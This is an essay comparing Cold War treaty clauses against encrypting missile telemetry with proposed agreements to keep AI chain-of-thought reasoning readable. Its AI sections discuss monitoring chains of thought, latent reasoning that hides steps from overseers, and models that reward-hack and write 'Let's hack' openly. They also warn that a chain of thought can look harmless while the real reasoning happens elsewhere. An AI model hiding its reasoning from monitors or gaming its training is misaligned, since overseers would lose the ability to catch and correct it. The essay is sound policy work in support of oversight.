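# Treaty Clauses Against Concealment as a Model for Keeping AI Reasoning Legible

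## Missile telemetry and AI chains of thought: the background

A concealment clause in a treaty forbids each party to hide what others need to see to verify compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union included such clauses in their nuclear arms agreements from 1972 onwards. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II, signed in 1979) and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I, signed in 1991) applied the idea to telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its builders during a test flight, by restricting its encryption.

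The most capable AI models work through hard problems by writing text that people can read, and many safety researchers fear that developers will move to designs that need less of it. Rival states might promise each other to keep that text readable, much as the superpowers made promises about missile data. Whether the missile pledge is a good model depends on how each signal is produced, who can receive it and how its makers can lose it.

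### Telemetry

When a ballistic missile lifts off, the cable linking it to the launch pad drops away, and its designers then depend on the data it radios back. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret CIA article from 1964 that the agency released thirty years later, describes the process. Sensors measure pressures, temperatures, fuel flow and acceleration. A transmitter sends the readings on many channels at once, and ground stations along the flight path relay them to the control centre, where in the 1960s each channel appeared as a line on a long strip of paper. To interpret the lines, engineers need a key showing which measurement each channel carries and a list of calibrations for converting a line's height into physical units.

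Any suitable antenna with a clear line to a missile can pick up the telemetry it broadcasts to friendly ground stations. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, took charge of collecting foreign telemetry in 1959. Bernard (2016) recounts in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* that the agency and the armed services went on to gather it from ground stations, ships and aircraft. One system, HARDBALL, stood on Shemya Island in Alaska to catch signals from Soviet missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. The analysts wanted to know what fuel a missile burned, how far it could fly, how accurate it was and how fast the programme was moving. The Space Review quotes an NSA analyst of the 1950s who valued one good intercept at five million dollars.

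The eavesdropper worked under two handicaps. The missile was usually below the horizon at launch, so the first part of the flight was missing, and the Soviet engineers' key and calibrations were missing too. Physics made up for some of this. A rocket with constant thrust grows lighter as it burns fuel, so its acceleration climbs along a curve that Brandwein gave as

a(K₁ − t) = K₂

where a is acceleration and t is time. K₁ is the stage's starting weight divided by the rate at which it burns propellant, and K₂ is its thrust divided by that same rate. A line that fitted the curve was probably the accelerometer. A second line with matching wobbles but a different shape was probably the pressure in the thrust chamber, since pressure drives thrust.

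The same curve gave information about payload. In Brandwein's example, the second stage ignites at 105 seconds and shuts down at 250. If it had kept burning, the curve would have run to infinity at 308 seconds, when the weight would have reached zero. The 58 seconds after shutdown therefore represent the combined weight of the payload and empty stage, and the 145 seconds of burning represent the weight of the propellant. The payload and empty stage together weighed two-fifths as much as the propellant, so the payload alone weighed less than that. An analyst who knew one of the actual weights from another source could convert the ratio into tonnes.

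According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), telemetry reveals a missile's launch weight, how many times it manoeuvred to release a warhead, and its throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads, guidance system and other equipment at the front end. This information helped to verify arms control limits on throw-weight and warhead numbers, which are hard to check from a photograph of a silo.

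### National technical means

The antennas that caught these signals were one kind of national technical means, the remote monitoring tools that a state uses without entering the other state's territory. These tools also include satellites and radars. *Verification Technologies* (1990), by the Office of Technology Assessment, reprints a 1983 State Department definition that covers photographic satellites, radars and optical systems on aircraft, and radars and telemetry antennas at sea and on land. The Office added that many other means remained classified.

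States came to rely on such tools because they could not agree on on-site inspection. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), the United States insisted on some form of it from 1946 to 1970, and the Soviet Union usually replied that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. By 1965, some American officials had concluded that they could count and classify missile launchers well enough remotely. In 1970 the Soviet Union refused to discuss inspection any further, which left only remote monitoring.

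Remote monitoring works only if the other side does not obstruct it. A state can jam a receiver or hide a missile under a roof. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to conceal their forces in ways that would impede verification.

Both governments had reasons to accept. The Soviet government kept foreign inspectors off its soil, and the American government got some assurance that it could keep observing a closed society with its satellites and antennas. The United States had the greater need for monitoring, though. Perry quotes John Newhouse, who wrote a history of the SALT talks, on how little the Soviet side stood to gain from direct access to American activities, few of which were secret.

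Neither government said publicly what monitoring tools it used. Bernard thinks the negotiators probably left "national technical means" undefined on purpose. They never settled where permitted monitoring ended and espionage began, and according to Perry the American delegation "did not inquire too closely" into the Soviet view. The vagueness helped both sides sign, but it also let either side argue later that a particular tool was not protected.

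### How a reasoning model writes a chain of thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers or acts. The text it writes for itself is its chain of thought, or CoT. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo compare this to people's need to work through complex problems in steps. An overseer who reads the steps can intervene before the model carries out a worrying plan.

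A model needs the text because of its architecture. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, each token passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of those below it. The model produces the next token at the top. Within the stack, information can move up, or across from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from a higher layer back to a lower one.

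Suppose a problem takes a thousand steps, each depending on the one before, and the model's stack of layers has room for only a hundred. The model cannot finish in a single pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result as a token, which re-enters at the bottom of the stack as new input, and continue from there. The text serves as its working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concludes that in a transformer any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the CoT at some point.

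Even if that argument is right and the text has to carry information, a person may not be able to understand it, because a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues argue that in practice a model learns to use words roughly as people do from its first training on huge amounts of human writing, and that this habit carries over into the CoT.

In the purest form of the later stage of training, developers reward the model for a correct final answer and don't grade its reasoning, so training doesn't directly push the model to make its CoT look innocent. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks have often written openly about it in the CoT, with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

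Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an overseer can tell what it is doing or intends to do from observable evidence, here mainly its CoT. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to hope that a CoT will be monitorable. The first is that the model needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. The second is that it tends to do so even on easier ones, though this reason is weaker because further training or an incentive to hide its reasoning could remove the tendency.

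### Latent reasoning

A model no longer needs to write down its intermediate steps if its developer gives information another route back to the first layers. Some experimental designs feed the model's internal numbers directly into earlier layers, and others run the same layers several times before producing a token. Both let the model carry out more steps between one written word and the next. Multi-step reasoning carried out in a model's internal numbers instead of in text is called latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether a model could do much more complex latent reasoning.

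Developers are attracted to having models reason in internal numbers instead of text because it improves performance. A token carries much less information than the long list of numbers behind it, and writing tokens takes time. In September 2026 the news site The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Hashim (2026) explained in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the commercial appeal is getting more out of a smaller and cheaper model.

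OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but said that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much the model can do before it has to write something down, was within a factor of two of GPT-4, the company's 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to put much of its reasoning into words. Some researchers still objected, arguing that no company should give up any monitorability for performance.

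### The comparison

No known earlier work compares encrypted telemetry with AI chains of thought. This comparison draws on the separate literatures on arms control verification and AI safety, and goes further than either.

Some writers have made related comparisons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) searched the nuclear record for methods that could serve an AI agreement. That record covers more than fifty years and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Baker counts only two other major agreements with such requirements in post-war arms control and nonproliferation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted an AI treaty that draws on the arms control bans on interfering with national technical means. An essay in War on the Rocks applies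 arms control scholarship to AI verification and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because it borrows ways of thinking about who must reveal what without assuming that AI rivals are in the same position as the nuclear powers were. The comparison between telemetry and chains of thought needs the same limit.

Telemetry and the CoT are most alike in their origin. Missile engineers transmit telemetry because they need it to fix the missile, and they would do so even without a treaty. Developers train models to write a CoT because it makes the models more capable. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes the CoT as essentially an artifact of that training. In both cases, outsiders' view of the system is a by-product of the maker's work, and the maker has no obligation to preserve that view unless someone creates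 such an obligation.

Both signals also help an outsider judge what the maker has built, though the similarity is looser here. An analyst could test a guess about a telemetry channel against the laws of motion, which would usually expose a wrong guess, but a reader of a CoT has no comparable test. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, a CoT may show only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part happens elsewhere in the model. A state with access to a rival's CoTs would therefore have weaker evidence than one with a clear telemetry tape.

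Design choices can prevent outsiders from reading missile telemetry or an AI's chain of thought. A missile builder can encrypt the telemetry, transmit it in a narrow beam, or store it in a capsule that the missile ejects for recovery. An AI developer can choose an architecture that reasons in internal numbers instead of text.

### Where the two cases differ

A state that encrypts its telemetry keeps the key, so its own engineers can still read the data. A developer that moves its model's reasoning out of text may be as unable to read it as everyone else, because no key decodes the model's internal numbers. Interpretability researchers try to read those numbers directly, but Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field needed further breakthroughs before developers could rely on it to oversee AI agents.

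A breach would be harder to repair with latent reasoning than with missile telemetry. Under START I, the parties exchanged tapes of their telemetry along with the information needed to interpret it. A developer accused of hiding latent reasoning could hand over every number in the model, and an inspector might still be unable to interpret the reasoning.

A Soviet missile designer gained nothing from sending telemetry unencrypted, but an AI developer benefits from a readable CoT because reading it is one of the few ways to catch its own model misbehaving. Hashim notes that OpenAI has caught misaligned behaviour during training this way. Developers who pledged to keep CoTs legible would therefore be promising something they already partly want, although they also have commercial reasons to adopt latent reasoning.

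Telemetry and CoTs differ just as much in who can access them. Missiles broadcast their telemetry, and a promise not to encrypt it was valuable because the other side already had antennas in place. A CoT normally stays on the developer's servers, so a ban on concealment would not by itself let a rival state read it. The rival would also need some right of access.

There are exceptions. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model sees all the text it writes. Companies also send some CoTs, in encrypted blocks, to customers whose software calls their models. Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, found that changing a block produced an error, but that the system accepted an unaltered old block in a new session, even under a different account. A customer holding such a block is much like an American listening post with a tape of encrypted telemetry,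 since both have the signal but cannot read it.

Opening the CoT to outsiders carries a risk that missile testing does not, since a missile's pressure gauge gives the same reading whoever receives the data. Korbak and colleagues fear that if users could see the CoT, developers would come under legal or reputational pressure to train it to look safe, and that such training could make it a poorer guide to what the model is doing. They therefore declined to recommend publishing it. Giving a few inspectors confidential access might avoid most of this pressure, but nobody has tried it between rival states.

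The remaining difference is that encrypting telemetry is a deliberate act, whereas a CoT can become less legible without anyone intending it. As developers use more computing power to train models with rewards for correct answers, the text may drift away from ordinary English, because nothing in the reward favours readable prose. A penalty on length, meant to save money, may lead a model to skip the steps an overseer most needs to see. Training a model to give final answers that please people can also alter its CoT, because the same parts of the model produce both.

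Even developers who deliberately choose a latent architecture usually do so for speed or cost, not to conceal reasoning. A clause that forbade only deliberate concealment would miss most of these cases. It would also need to require developers to measure legibility during training and act when it falls. Korbak and colleagues suggest, for example, going back to an earlier saved version of the model whose CoT was still monitorable.

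## Choosing the form of the ban: treaty wording from 1972 to New START

The earliest concealment clauses forbade only deliberate concealment. Over the next four decades, American and Soviet, later Russian, negotiators dropped the word "deliberate", banned particular ways of hiding telemetry and, for fifteen years, required each side to send the other its test data. Their treaties offer three forms of obligation to choose from: a general standard against concealment that impedes verification, a flat ban on named techniques, and a duty to hand over the data with the means to interpret it.

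### The general standard of 1972

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. In both, each party promised to use its national technical means of verification within international law and not to interfere with the other party's. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. A final sentence exempted current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

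Neither 1972 text mentions telemetry. Their limits applied mostly to things a satellite could photograph, such as silos, submarines and large radars, and encrypting a missile's broadcast did little to hide those. The drafters also did not specify how a party could show that concealment was deliberate, or how much obstruction counted as impeding. They left such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that could discuss them but not rule on them.

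### SALT II and the encryption of telemetry

SALT II set limits that neither side could check from photographs. Each side could flight-test only one new type of light land-based missile. Neither could test an existing type with more reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) than it had carried before. Other limits depended on launch-weight and throw-weight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) reproduces the concealment article, Article XV, along with agreed statements and common understandings that President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev also signed.

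The article repeats the 1972 wording, and the attached statements add the new material. Concealment counted as deliberate if a party carried it out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". Under this definition, the party had to intend to obstruct the other side's monitoring. Intending to put up a roof, for example, was not enough. The ban now extended to testing, so a party could not hide which launcher had fired a missile. It also covered shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification. Parties could still test decoys and other aids for getting warheads past defences, even though these are designed to deceive radar.

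SALT II's telemetry clause was a permission with an exception. Each party could transmit its test data however it liked, including in encrypted form, but could not deliberately deny the data to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". A party alleging a breach therefore had to show that the other side had deliberately withheld telemetry and that this had made it harder to verify compliance with a particular provision. A party could encrypt a channel that reported only the accuracy of the guidance system, because the treaty did not limit accuracy. Encrypting a channel that reported acceleration was much riskier, because acceleration helps to reveal throw-weight.

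SALT II did not specify which telemetry channels mattered or how much encryption was too much, and the US and Soviet governments later quarrelled over both. Under Article XVII, the Standing Consultative Commission would consider cases of unintended obstruction, so either side could raise them without accusing the other of a violation. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, though both governments said for some years that they would respect its terms.

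### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Article XII again barred interference with national technical means and concealment that impeded them, but it omitted the word "deliberate", so a party that impeded verification by concealment broke the treaty whatever its motive. Ordinary cover in missile deployment areas, such as weather shelters, remained legal.

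The INF Treaty has no telemetry clause. The parties had promised to destroy whole classes of missile and never test them again, so there was no performance limit to verify with flight data. But the treaty did require them to reveal certain longer-range mobile missiles that it did not ban. For up to three years, if one side asked, the other had to open the roofs over these missiles and bring them out where satellites could photograph them.

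### START I: the ban on named techniques

START I, signed in July 1991, used all three forms. Its Article IX contains the general standard. According to the American government's analysis, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, the negotiators took the ban on interference verbatim from the ABM Treaty. The ban on concealment omits "deliberate", as the INF Treaty's does. It exempts missile bases, deployment areas and weather shelters, and expressly applies to test ranges.

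Article X deals only with telemetry and drops the SALT II test of whether verification was impeded. Under the text in Equipo Nizkor's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a party testing a missile had to take measurements on board and broadcast all the resulting data, but it could choose what to measure. According to the American analysis, this duty was included because a party could otherwise have flown a missile without broadcasting and then claimed that it had no telemetry to share.

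During the flight, the party could not engage in "any activity that denies full access to telemetric information". The word "including" then introduces four techniques, so the list is not exhaustive. The descriptions below draw on the American analysis and on the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty. The exceptions come from the department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), which incorporates later amendments.

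| Banned technique | What it meant | What the parties still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reversibly scrambling the data so that it looks random and outsiders cannot read it | Data about the front section, where the warheads sit, once it had separated from the rest of the missile. This applied to former and retired missile types, and to two flights a year of one current type |
| Jamming | Creating interference on the broadcast frequencies | Nothing |
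| Narrow directional beaming | Aiming the signal so that only a few places can receive it | Nothing |
| Encapsulation | Recording data on board instead of broadcasting it, and recovering the recording later | Reentry-vehicle data from the part of the descent when radio fails; for the American Minuteman II, reentry-vehicle data from the whole flight |

Each party was also limited to eleven flight tests a year that used encryption or encapsulation, and a flight that used both counted twice. A stricter limit of four applied to each type of missile the party had ever tested with a dispensing mechanism, the small powered platform that aims and releases warheads one after another.

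The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another American government document, explains why the parties permitted encapsulation. When a reentry vehicle enters the atmosphere, a layer of charged particles called plasma forms around it and blocks radio signals, so engineers have to record the measurements and collect them afterwards. The Minuteman II recorded its reentry data throughout the flight, and redesigning such an old missile would have been difficult and expensive.

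These exceptions did not cover the data that START I's limits depended on. Neither side could ever encrypt data about a missile's stages or its dispensing mechanism, or include such data in the reentry vehicle's own broadcast, where encryption was sometimes legal. The parties also agreed not to fly long-range missiles with reentry vehicles from space launch sites. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American analysis describes this as a guard against evading the rules on data denial.

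### START I: the duty to hand over data

After each flight, the testing party owed the other side a package of recordings and explanations. The original deadline was 50 days, and the parties' joint commission later extended it to 65. As the U.S. Department of State's text of the protocol sets out, the package contained:

- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, and of any encapsulated recordings that the party had recovered;
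- a summary of each tape, with the recording speed, the tracks, the frequencies and an account of any gaps;
- a description of how the data stream was organised, down to the order of the bits, the place of each item and any method of compression;
- the names of the channels needed to work out the missile's acceleration, the moments when its parts separated and the release of its reentry vehicles, with the factors for converting those readings into physical units;
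- a profile of the missile's acceleration in three dimensions, with at least five values a second and a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared.

American analysts in the 1960s had to guess which channel was which and how to calibrate it. The sender now provided some of this information through diplomats, but had to name only the channels listed above. For the others, it only had to provide labels that told them apart, so the recipient might never learn what those channels measured.

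The treaty's limits explain this selection. START I capped each side's total throw-weight at 3,600 tonnes, and the acceleration data helped to verify compliance. The number of warheads the parties attributed to a new type of missile depended partly on how many reentry vehicles it had released in tests. If the dispensing mechanism made the motions of releasing a warhead without releasing one, the parties counted that as a release too.

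A recipient could compare the tapes with whatever its own antennas had picked up, except for encapsulated data, which nobody could intercept. The protocol therefore required the reentry vehicle that recorded these data to broadcast, where possible, its measurements from before and after the plasma phase and some from during it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the protocol analysis, these broadcasts helped the monitoring side verify that the tapes were authentic. A party that had taken no relevant measurements still had to provide an acceleration profile estimated by its engineers.

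Most of the remaining provisions concern practical obstacles. If a tape was incomplete or too poor to process, the recipient could complain, and the sender had 45 days to explain or supply a new copy. Each side demonstrated its playback machines, made them available to the other and offered training and spare parts. The U.S. Department of State's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback* lists what the United States and Russia had to provide. The Department's *Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* required everything about one flight to arrive together. Its *Releasability of Telemetric Information* forbids the recipient from publishing the data unless the parties agree otherwise.

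Ratification took until 1994, but the two governments pledged to stop encrypting sooner. Two days before signing the treaty, they made matching statements that they would stop all encryption and jamming in flight tests, starting 120 days after signature. The pledges would last for a year, or until the treaty took effect if that came sooner. The American analysis of the protocol calls this commitment "a separate, voluntary act with no legal nexus to the Treaty".

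### New START's narrower duty

New START, signed in April 2010, kept the general standard but dropped most of the rest. Its Article X repeats the promises not to interfere with national technical means and not to use concealment measures that impede verification. Article IX leaves the exchange of telemetry to mutual agreement, and the protocol caps it at five launches a year, with an equal number from each side.

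The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, gave the testing party most of the control. Before a launch, that party decided whether it might offer the data. If so, it announced the frequencies in advance and could not encrypt the telemetry or otherwise block access to the signal. On all its other launches it could use "any method of denying access to telemetric information". No exchange could begin until the joint commission had agreed how much data each side would provide, and the parties excluded data from reentry vehicles. The recipient still got recordings and a description of their format, but no longer got the acceleration profile. The annex also did not require the sender to provide the factors for converting readings into physical units.

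In practice the commission settled on less than the cap, and the parties agreed to exchange data on just one launch from 2011. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, called this a bad precedent that made the exchanges less useful.

The duty to share flight data shrank because the limits had changed. New START did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually mounted on deployed missiles, which inspectors could check at the bases. Flight data therefore no longer verified any central limit. Russia also opposed sharing the data, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote during the negotiations that the issue was delaying the treaty. Russia was developing new long-range missiles at the time and the United States was not, so a full exchange would have revealed more to the United States.

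Article X could ban concealment and still allow encrypted telemetry on most launches only because of this change. If no limit depends on telemetry, encrypting it does not impede verification. Critics of the narrow exchange fairly pointed out that telemetry can help show how many warheads a missile can carry, and so how quickly Russia could have expanded its forces if it had abandoned the treaty. This information is useful even when every current limit can be checked another way, but a standard tied to compliance does not protect access to it.

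### The end of New START

New START and its central limits expired on 5 February 2026, as DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the next day (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security*, 2026). The treaty allowed a single five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) gives the same expiry date and records Russia's suspension of the treaty in February 2023. The telemetry exchange stopped in 2023.

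TASS reported that the ministry also said neither party was still bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations" connected with the treaty. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits and said it never received a formal American answer. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* describes that proposal as covering the central limits, which are numerical, so accepting it would not by itself have revived the articles on telemetry and concealment.

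The older clauses had already lapsed. START I expired in December 2009, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019. No US-Russian missile treaty now restricts encrypting telemetry or concealing long-range missiles. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 bars interference with national technical means, but it covers underground nuclear tests and has no clause on concealment. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported in February that no negotiations on new limits were under way, although President Trump had called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

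### The three forms applied to a chain of thought

No known source carries these forms over to AI reasoning, so the comparison here is an extrapolation from the treaty texts.

Under a general standard, rival states would promise not to conceal their models' reasoning in ways that impede verification. The missile treaties used this standard to protect verification of their other limits. It covered little under New START, because none of that treaty's limits required telemetry to verify. An AI agreement that used the standard would therefore need a rule that CoTs help to check, such as a ban on using models for certain kinds of weapons research. The agreement could instead protect legibility for its own sake, much as Article X of START I did for telemetry. Under that article, a party could not defend encryption by arguing that it had done no harm.

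A drafter would also have to decide whether to include the word "deliberate". Under SALT II's definition, a developer that adopted latent reasoning for speed would not be in breach, but under the INF and START I wording it would be as soon as the change impeded verification. The stricter wording would also cover a developer whose model's CoT accidentally drifted out of plain English during training, which seems harsh. SALT II's provision for unintended obstruction suggests a milder approach, where the developer would have to explain and correct the problem without being accused of cheating.

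The general standard covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It would also let companies encrypt CoTs against thieves and competitors, as long as inspectors had another way to read them. But the accuser would have to prove harm and, under the SALT II wording, intent as well.

A flat ban on named techniques makes a breach easier to establish. The list might include encrypting raw CoTs to withhold them from inspectors, giving inspectors edited summaries instead, and using latent reasoning beyond a set amount. Latent reasoning needs separate wording because START I's definitions do not cover it. They describe encryption as a "reversible transformation", and latent reasoning has no readable original to restore. Encapsulation is closer, since the information exists but the missile does not broadcast it, yet engineers can recover a capsule and read the recording. The ban on latent reasoning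 would also need a threshold, because every transformer does some computation between written words.

The ways to hide a radio signal are limited, and the four on START I's list probably covered most of what a missile builder would try. AI architectures change much faster, so a closed list could be out of date within a year or two. The word "including," which leaves the list open, is a safeguard worth copying, and so is the duty to measure and broadcast. A model that writes no CoT encrypts and withholds nothing, so a list of forbidden techniques might miss it unless the clause also required models to write down their reasoning.

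The duty to hand over data would require a developer to give inspectors the raw CoTs from agreed runs and whatever they needed to interpret them, including at least the model version, its instructions and the results of any tools it used. The case for this form is stronger with AI than it was with missiles, because a rival can't pick up a CoT with an antenna as it could missile telemetry.

It is also harder to carry out. A START I recipient could compare the tapes with its own intercepts, but an inspector given a file of CoTs would have no independent copy to check it against. Models also produce far too much reasoning to hand over in full, so the parties would have to take samples. Under New START, the testing party chose which launches to offer. An AI developer with the same freedom could offer its best-behaved model, so inspectors would need a say in the choice.

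Protecting secrets is another difficulty. START I's negotiators could require an explanation of only a few telemetry channels. A CoT is harder to separate in this way, because the passage that reveals a model's plans may also contain a customer's data or a trade secret. START I's rule against publication would help here, and might also ease the pressure to make CoTs look safe, which was a concern of Korbak and colleagues.

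Disclosure cannot make latent reasoning readable, because there is no decryption key to hand over. An agreement that relied on handing over data would also need to ban techniques that leave nothing readable to hand over. This suggests that START I is a better model than SALT II or New START, with the general standard kept to cover methods missing from the list. START I is also the longest and most intrusive of the three. States unwilling to go that far could copy the pledges of July 1991, when each government announced that it would stop encrypting for a year if the other did.

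## Detecting concealment: what monitors could see of Soviet missile tests

SALT II banned encryption of telemetry only where it impeded verification. To apply that test, the American government had to know which measurements it was losing and whether it could get the same information another way. Its analysts could quickly spot encrypted telemetry but found it much harder to work out what the encryption hid. For some of the treaty's limits, even unencrypted telemetry might not have settled whether the Soviet Union was complying.

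### From telemetry to throw-weight

Throw-weight mattered because a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Americans debating the strategic balance in the late 1970s often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 per cent of US land-based long-range missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400.

Analysts who wanted to estimate throw-weight first had to find the useful channels. John Pike and Jonathan Rich, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) in defence of the arms treaties, put the usual number of channels at 40 to 60. Brandwein explains that every flight needs certain measurements, including acceleration and the pressure in the thrust chamber. A missile that pumps liquid fuel will probably also report pump pressures, turbine speed and the flow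 of fuel and oxidiser. Engine shutdown helps analysts tell these readings apart, because pressures in the feed system drop to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to stop.

The acceleration curve gave analysts only a ratio of weights. To convert the ratio into tonnes, they needed the size of the tanks. Propellant sloshing in a tank makes the level readings oscillate. While the liquid is deep enough, the rate of oscillation depends only on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, so analysts who knew the acceleration could calculate the diameter. The pipe that carries propellant from the upper tank past the lower one is about as long as the lower tank. Like an organ pipe, it vibrates at a lower pitch the longer it is, so analysts could use the pitch to estimate the lower tank's length.

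Level readings also helped analysts identify the propellants. If the level falls twice as fast in one tank as in another of the same width, the engine is burning two volumes of one liquid for each volume of the other. That ratio suits nitric acid, whereas liquid oxygen burns efficiently with common fuels at ratios below 1.6 to 1.

An analyst who knew the tank size and the type of propellant could estimate how much the stage burned each second. To use invented weights in Brandwein's example, suppose the second stage burned 14.5 tonnes in its 145 seconds, or 0.1 tonnes a second. Multiplying that rate by K₁, which is 203 seconds in the example, gives a weight of 20.3 tonnes for the stage and its payload at ignition. Subtracting the burned propellant leaves 5.8 tonnes at shutdown. If the empty stage weighed 1.8 tonnes, the payload weighed 4 tonnes.

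Brandwein warned that a wrong conclusion would cause errors throughout the rest of the analysis. If the analysts in this example had overestimated the propellant by a tenth, they would have put the remaining weight at about 6.4 tonnes. Subtracting the same 1.8 tonnes for the empty stage would have given a payload of 4.6 tonnes, about 15 per cent too high.

Analysts could count warheads from the telemetry channels that reported the release of reentry vehicles and the motion of the dispensing mechanism, and radar offered a separate count. *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979), a paper written at Ohio State University in support of the treaty, notes that analysts could detect the warheads directly by radar and also infer their number from the mechanism's movements. The treaty limited the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, to ten warheads and the smaller SS-19 to six, so a test that released more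 would have been a breach.

### The collectors

Bernard stresses that analysts could not answer their questions with any single technical sensor. The United States combined telemetry with radar, infrared and optical data, and in 1964 it set up a joint centre to alert all its collectors when a test seemed near. Ships such as the *General H.H. Arnold* then sailed for the Pacific impact area. Operators recorded the telemetry on magnetic tape, and a processing centre in Washington prepared it for the analysts.

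The table below draws mainly on Milburn and Watman's account of what each sensor contributed. The point about re-entry comes from the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association and explains why ships were still needed after the first Rhyolite telemetry satellites went up in 1970 and 1973.

| Collector | What it could supply | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ground telemetry stations | Telemetry, received with large antennas around the clock | Launches were usually below the horizon, and stations needed a friendly host country |
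| Telemetry satellites | Telemetry from launch and the middle of the flight | Poor results during re-entry |
| Photographic satellites | New silos, submarines under construction and missiles in transit | Cloud, and no direct measurement of weight |
| Infrared satellites | The heat of a launch and the early track of the missile | Little information about what was inside |
| Line-of-sight radars | Path, range and the approximate size and shape of the missile | Blocked by the curve of the earth |
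| Over-the-horizon radars | Detection of a launch, and a disturbance in the upper atmosphere typical of each missile type | No detailed data on the reentry vehicle |
| Ships and aircraft near the impact area | The number, weight and flight behaviour of reentry vehicles | They had to be in place before the test |

These sensors overlapped but didn't all measure the same thing. A ship's radar could help analysts estimate the weight of the falling warheads, which Pike and Rich say made up about half the throw-weight of most missiles. Telemetry was one of the better ways to learn about the other half, which included the dispensing mechanism, its propellant and the guidance system. Pike and Rich considered telemetry redundant for most of SALT II's limits, such as those on missile numbers, but accepted that it was important for throw-weight.

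### The loss of the Iranian sites

The United States lost two CIA listening posts in Iran in early 1979, after the revolution. An Iranian account in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024) places important CIA bases near Behshahr and at Kabkan in Khorasan. A former CIA official, in a letter reprinted in *Press Clippings July 1979*, put the Iranian posts only 600 miles from the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the posts had worked with satellites to monitor most Soviet missile tests and determine each missile's length, diameter and launch weight.

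The loss affected other collectors too. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), in the trade magazine Aviation Week, quotes Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency who opposed the treaty. Graham said the posts had kept a 24-hour watch, which gave satellites and aircraft in Alaska notice that a missile was coming.

The Carter administration planned to fill part of the gap with U-2 aircraft. One of Robinson's official sources warned that the planes' antennas were much less sensitive than ground equipment and that crews would need ample warning of a test. Graham added that the Caucasus mountains would obstruct stations in Turkey. He was campaigning against SALT II and called the administration's verification claims a fraud, but the horizon and the weight of the equipment were real constraints.

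Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, acknowledged that the loss of the posts in Iran had impaired the detection of cheating, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*. Senators critical of the treaty passed a version of his secret testimony to the New York Times. In that version, *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* reports, he said that fully making up for the loss would take until 1984. Defense Secretary Harold Brown agreed about the date but argued that the country did not need every lost capability to verify SALT II. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* records that some officials thought Turner had exaggerated the value of telemetry.

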